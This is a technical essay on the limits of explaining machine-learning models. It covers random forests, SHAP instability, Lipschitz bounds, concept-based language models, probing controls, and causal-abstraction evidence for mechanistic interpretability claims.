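By default, the widely used scikit-learn library builds a random forest from 100 trees and keeps splitting each one until every leaf contains only one label. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training data, which has about a 63% chance of including any given person. Suppose the labels are coin flips and no two people have the same record. About 63 of the 100 trees are then trained on a given person's label and reproduce it, and about half of the other 37 match it by chance. The random label gets about 82 of the 100 votes on average, so the forest almost always returns it.

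Boosted trees are more limited. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the XGBoost library stops each tree at depth 6 by default. A model with 100 trees of depth 3 has at most 700 splits and 800 leaf values. If the splits are spread evenly over ten features, they divide the input space into about 3 × 10¹⁸ cells, but those 800 leaf values determine the scores in all of them.

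The number and depth of the trees do restrict the model, but the theorems for single trees are a poor way to exploit that restriction. A single tree that contains all the splits of the 100 small trees can have depth 300, and the theorem on counterfactuals would then require a sample of about 10⁹⁰ people. A useful result for boosted trees would have to use the small number of leaf values directly.

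### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even someone who knows the bank's data and software can't tell exactly which function training produced. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. If the bank retrains the model 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest.

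Boosting makes this worse. When the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it captures most of the signal they share, so later trees gain little from the other. In an idealised model, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the second, where ρ is their correlation, or 2.8 times as much when ρ = 0.8. The trees of a random forest are trained independently, so the imbalance averages out as their number grows.

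If equally accurate models get different SHAP scores, the scores rule some of those models out. This matters to the applicant only if the models also treat people differently. When two features are closely related, a model that relies on one may agree with a model that relies on the other for nearly every real person. The models may differ mainly on combinations of values that hardly anyone has, but SHAP evaluates models on those combinations too.

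The proposed remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals in the ranking to below 1%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the particular model used to refuse the applicant. Developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead.

### What training favours

Networks can memorise random labels, yet they predict well when the labels are real, so training must favour some functions over others. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this preference on functions small enough to analyse in detail. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and returned yes or no. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

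Mingard and colleagues first gave untrained networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of outputs. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 labels perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. They did worse on simple targets when larger initial weights weakened the bias toward simple functions. All the networks did badly on very complex targets.

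This is good evidence that trained networks are far from arbitrary functions. It supports a prior like the one discussed for Gaussian processes, but it doesn't shrink F, because complex functions remain possible.

The preference for simplicity may also be for the wrong kind of simplicity. The rule "answer yes if an odd number of inputs are yes" is short, but its answer changes whenever any single input changes. Someone who knows only that f has a short description therefore can't infer that similar people get similar decisions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the length of a function's description depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions on new data. The classical theorems are about the capacity of a class, and a class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated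 functions.

The complexity of the trained function also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a trade-off between a short description of the function and a short description of the errors it leaves. This favors a simple shortcut when data is scarce, but as data increases, a complex feature can reduce the errors enough to justify its longer description. The networks in the paper's experiments switched from simple to complex features at the points the theory predicted. A bank with millions of records may therefore get a more complicated function than a bank with thousands, even if both use the same software.

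### How steep are trained networks?

If a trained network varies slowly, a bound on its slope would make counterfactuals informative. The smallest such bound, the Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard to compute exactly, so researchers look for lower and upper limits on it. The largest gradient found at a sample of inputs gives a lower limit, and the product of all the layers' largest stretching factors gives an upper limit.

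Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared lower and upper limits on how steeply a network's output can change with its input. For a small network with two input features, the limits were 135.8 and 389.1. The steepest gradient they found at a million points spread over the whole input space was 144.2. For ResNet50, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, the two limits were about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

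Upper limits grow so quickly because multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants amounts to assuming that every layer stretches its input as much as possible in the same direction. In a residual network like ResNet50, each block adds a function of its input to the input itself. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 plus the constant of the added function. If there are 50 blocks and each added function has a constant of 1, the bound for the whole network is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

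Khromov and Singh argue that the lower limit is much closer to the true value. In another ImageNet network, they looked for steeper gradients by mixing the images where the gradients were steepest, but the gradients at the mixtures were less than twice as large. More weights do not necessarily make a network steeper either. As they widened their networks, the limits first rose and then fell.

Recent measurements on language models also show mostly small gradients. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, measured how fast the prediction error of LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, changes with the numbers that represent each input token. This gradient was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens, but a very few caused large spikes. When they stored the weights with only 3 bits each, the gradients rose noticeably although the error hardly changed. Compressing a model this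 way could therefore make it less smooth without much effect on its score in an ordinary accuracy test.

However smooth a network is, an applicant can use a bound on its slope only under three conditions:

- **She has to know it.** If the bank says nothing about the slope, she has to keep the steep functions in F.
- **It has to be tight.** If a counterfactual scores 0.2 and the bank guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 10¹⁵, everyone within 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of it gets the loan, which is true and useless.
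- **Somebody has to be able to check it.** Sampled gradients can refute a bound but can't prove one, since a steep place may lie between the samples. An auditor who has the weights can verify the product of the layers' factors, but that is the loose limit.

A bank can get a tighter guarantee by certifying only a small region. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute a proven upper limit on the slope of a feedforward network inside a ball. They work layer by layer, using limits on how much each unit's input can vary within the ball. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of layers, and in very small balls the limit comes close to the size of the gradient at the centre.

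Suppose the bank certifies a slope of at most 2 within 0.15 of a counterfactual that scores 0.2. Everyone within 0.1 of the counterfactual then gets the loan, whatever the network does elsewhere. An explanation card needs this kind of regional guarantee, but the guarantee is tightest in small balls, which contain the fewest people.

### Networks built to be smooth

One can also build the limit into the network. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and anyone with the weights can check this. Günther and colleagues report that Serrurier and colleagues (2023) trained such networks and argued that they have desirable properties for explanation.

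A Lipschitz constant of 1 hardly restricts the decisions by itself. If a bank divides a score function with L = 100 by 100, the new function has L = 1 and makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0. Every score is also a hundred times closer to the threshold, so the radius |f(x_C)|/L within which a counterfactual's decision is certain stays the same. The bound is useful only if training also keeps the scores away from the threshold.

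In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much such limits reduce accuracy. They had to modify the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, because its usual attention mechanism has no global Lipschitz constant. Their bounds use a distance rescaled to account for the number of features.

| Network | Data | Proven bound on L | Accuracy |
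|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 7,618.8 | about 45% |
| Small image network, constrained | CIFAR-10 | 15.2 | about 45% |
| Transformer, 2 million weights | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| Transformer, 145 million weights | Internet text | below 10 | 21.2% |
| Transformer, 145 million weights, weaker constraint | Internet text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |

The small image network kept its accuracy with a bound 500 times lower. The constrained network gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images, but that probability fell more slowly when Newhouse and colleagues altered the images to make it misclassify them. The tight bound nearly halved the larger transformer's accuracy. The version that matched the ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy has a valid bound, but at 10²⁶⁴ it is too large to be of practical use. The true constant may be far smaller, since the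 network's internal values stayed well below the worst-case limits.

Gradient explanations also need a bound β on the model's curvature. Networks built from max(u, 0) have no finite β, because their gradient jumps at every kink. For networks with smooth units, we can calculate β from bounds on each layer. If each layer has a slope of at most 1 and a curvature of at most c, then m layers have a curvature of at most mc, so ten layers with c = 0.5 give β = 5.

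Srinivas and colleagues (2022) trained low-curvature networks. Günther and colleagues cite this work, along with that of Serrurier and colleagues, as evidence that image classifiers can have both low curvature and high accuracy. This suggests that restricting curvature need not greatly reduce accuracy. But curvature measured at test images gives only a lower bound on a network's maximum curvature, just as sampled slopes give only a lower bound on its maximum slope. A 1-Lipschitz network can also still have high curvature. An applicant who is given a gradient therefore needs a proven upper bound, β, on the curvature itself.

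A picture of an ordinary image network's gradient often looks like noise. When the network is robust, meaning that it resists small deliberate changes to the image, people can often recognise the object in the gradient picture. Günther and colleagues see a connection between this observation and their theorems on curvature.

How readable a gradient is seems only loosely connected to how informative it is. If a model is known to be linear, its gradient is informative even if it looks like noise, while a gradient that clearly outlines a dog can be uninformative. Readable gradients may be a sign that the network varies slowly, but unlike the limits enforced by Newhouse and colleagues, they do not guarantee it. Training a network to withstand particular attacks also does not prove that it withstands all others.

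### A shallow tree in place of the network

Some complex classifiers behave almost like a simple one. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a shallow decision tree can agree with a yes-or-no classifier on all but a share ε of the population. The tree may ask any questions from a chosen set, such as whether a feature is below some value. If this set has finite capacity, they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

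- For some population, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees get arbitrarily close for every population, but no limit on their depth depends only on ε.
- One fixed depth is enough for every population and every ε.

There are no cases in between, such as a depth that must grow slowly as ε shrinks. Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a classifier that approves everyone inside a disk. If the tree can split only on horizontal position, it can't separate two people when one is directly above the other. If it can make straight cuts in any direction, it can approximate the disk as closely as one likes, but it needs more cuts the more people are crowded around the edge. If nobody is within a certain distance outside the edge, a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits into the gap, so a fixed depth is enough.

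The bank's linear formula belongs to the second case if each split in the tree can test only one feature. The tree then has to approximate a sloping line with a staircase, which takes more steps the closer applicants are to the line. But the theorem requires a single depth that works for every possible population. A bank has only one population, and a shallow tree may do well on it. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the tree.

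If the bank truthfully announced that some tree of depth 3 agrees with its network on 99% of applicants, a counterfactual would still not be informative. The remaining 1% could lie in tiny boxes around any sampled people, like the exceptions in an imperfect anchor, so the class of possible models can still fit any labels. Publishing the tree would help much more, because the applicant could then predict the decision for a randomly chosen person with 99% reliability, without a counterfactual.

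### Language models built around concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built explanations into a language model from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and passes its internal state through a layer of concepts that people can understand just before the output. To train this layer, they built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts. Another part of the layer holds whatever the labelled concepts do not cover.

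The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so there is no need to estimate these contributions afterwards with a linear fit, as LIME does.

The concept layer appears to reduce performance moderately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effects of the concepts and of training with less computing power. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer shifted the curve of performance against computing power by a small, fixed amount, and the penalty did not grow with model size. The larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled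 remainder.

The exact sum is a restriction that a receiver can know and check, but it covers only the last step. If she knows that step's weights, she can calculate how the scores would change if one concept became stronger and the rest of the layer stayed the same. But how strongly a different text would activate each concept still depends on the billions of weights before the layer, and the sum doesn't limit how abruptly those activations can change from one text to the next.

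## Does looking inside the network avoid the problem?

The theorems so far concern a receiver who doesn't know the function. A researcher who has the network's weights knows it, since she can compute f at any input. Her F contains only f, so its complexity is 0 and no gradient or counterfactual can lower it. She may still not understand how the network gets its answers, because it is hard for a person to learn anything from a list of a billion weights.

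Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for simpler algorithms that people can follow. For example, they might claim that a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. This raises a question much like the loan applicant's: could they have said the same of any network?

The resemblance is only an analogy, because f is known here and the theorems of Günther and colleagues don't apply. The class that needs restricting is also different. It is the set of correspondences between a network's internal states and an algorithm's steps, rather than the set of possible models. A researcher has to specify such a correspondence to claim that the network runs the algorithm. If she allows every possible correspondence, every network may match every algorithm, and a match then doesn't rule out any other algorithm.

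### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers raised an earlier version of this worry about probes. To build a probe, they record a network's internal activations for many words and train a small classifier to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from those activations. If the probe is accurate, the network may represent the property, or the activations may only identify the word and the probe may have learned which words have which property.

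*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Each distinct word is given a random tag, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict the tags. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent random tags, so any success should come from the probe. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

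In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests there suggested the opposite.

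Researchers now design controls for the specific task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a language model's internal state into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

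Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing it and seeing whether the network's behavior changes.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm counts as a simplified description of a network, and it relies on such changes. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain different ones, and no otherwise. One candidate algorithm computes L (whether the first two objects are equal) and R (whether the last two are equal), and answers yes if L and R have the same value.

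For the input A A B C, L is true and R is false, so the answer is no. For D E F F, L is false. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace L with its value from the second, L and R are both false and the answer becomes yes. To make the same swap in the network, a researcher records the part of its activations that supposedly represents L for D E F F and inserts it into the run on A A B C. She then checks whether the answer changes to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

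Single neurons rarely correspond to L or R, so researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. Some of these numbers are assigned to L, some to R, and the rest to nothing in the algorithm. Researchers swap the numbers for L, convert the list back into activations with the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

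Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
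- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition may look demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights meet it with probability 1.

The proof treats φ as an enormous lookup table. The activations identify the input, so φ can compute the algorithm's value of L from them and store it in L's place, while a spare number records the input. After a swap, the list usually combines numbers that no single input would produce. The inverse of φ can therefore send that list to any activations, including some that lead to the algorithm's answer. Such a map computes the algorithm itself, and it can fit any algorithm much as an interpolating class can fit any labels.

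### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the four-object task. Accuracy for the algorithm above fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a flexible non-linear map. The most complex maps scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

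They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since an untrained model does not solve the task.

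Some searches failed, including one for an algorithm that stores the first object in the four-object task. Even the non-linear map scored only about 50% for that algorithm. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, probably because it was too small to memorise that many.

### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

Linear maps gave more believable results. For the largest Pythia model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training and was close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

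Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for the equality of two objects. This is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", which has different intermediate results. With linear maps, the algorithm the network had learned scored perfectly, and the other scored only about 75% or 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

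This test favours linear maps, because the training put each intermediate result in its own group of neurons. It shows that linear maps can distinguish the two algorithms when the encoding is linear, but ordinary training does not necessarily produce such an encoding.

Restricting φ to linear maps amounts to assuming that the network represents each variable along one or more fixed directions in activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite work that relies on this assumption for tasks from arithmetic to sentiment analysis. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. This is weak evidence for the assumption, since most of those studies searched only with linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts,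 also searches only with linear maps.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a counterexample from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes the symbol, and the vector's order of magnitude encodes the position. A search limited to linear maps could miss such a variable even though the network uses it. Linear maps may therefore miss the algorithm a network uses, while unrestricted maps find algorithms it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

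### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using as an example the absurd claim that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

A simplified version needs only two activations. Let g be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and suppose the network ignores g when it picks the verb. It uses only s, and picks a plural verb if s is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both. Now choose the linear map

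u = g + s, v = g,

and assign u to the supposed gender variable. For "the woman", u = 0. If we insert this into the run for "the man", where v = −1, then converting back gives s = u − v = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives s = −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results agree with the absurd claim, although gender never affects the verb in normal use. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

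Most researchers allow only rotations, a narrower class of linear maps. In this example, a rotation could raise s to at most 0, so the verb would stay singular. If g were −2 and +2 instead, a rotation would also be enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such false matches exist for linear maps if the inputs are separated widely enough, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations yielded the false gender feature in Pythia-1b. More worryingly, they also yielded a similar false feature for a plausible claim, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Under that claim, inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible maps could produce this effect reliably, but rotations could not.

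The model seems to rely very little on the two directions that this map uses. Removing them lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same carry information could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than 10, and such shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

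### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without flexible maps, a network can have many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to search for explanations almost exhaustively.

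The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR with everything else removed. They found 85 perfect ones. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

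Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so the number of valid circuits in one is unknown.

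An explanation that isn't unique can still be informative, since it may rule out many others. Someone who only wants to predict the output of the XOR network can use any of the 45,543 explanations. But claiming that the network computes XOR in one particular way is unjustified if another way passes the same tests. Méloux and colleagues mention preferring the sparsest circuit, but sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

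### How to make a match mean something

Putnam and Searle raised a similar problem long before these experiments. They argued that if we can map physical states to a program's states freely enough, almost any object implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on the class of permitted maps. They suggest judging claims about implementation by how well they help us generalise and predict. Models built to be interpretable, such as Steerling-8B, partly avoid the choice of maps because their designers decide in advance what some activations stand for.

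A flexible map can be informative if it has to work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained and tested the map on different names, even complex non-linear maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. However, this result covers only one model and one task, and the false features in *Parasite Features* also passed on held-out data.

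**Comparing with random networks.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In a similar example from the paper, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. It would also have exposed the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. It might not expose the false carrying feature, since a random network can't add.

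**Testing the network in other ways.** Sutter, Yao and colleagues discovered that the carrying feature was false by moving the activations to many points in the plane of the map's two directions, instead of only swapping in values from other inputs. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends combining several safeguards: giving each variable of the algorithm its own separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures reduce the risk of contrived maps but do not eliminate it.
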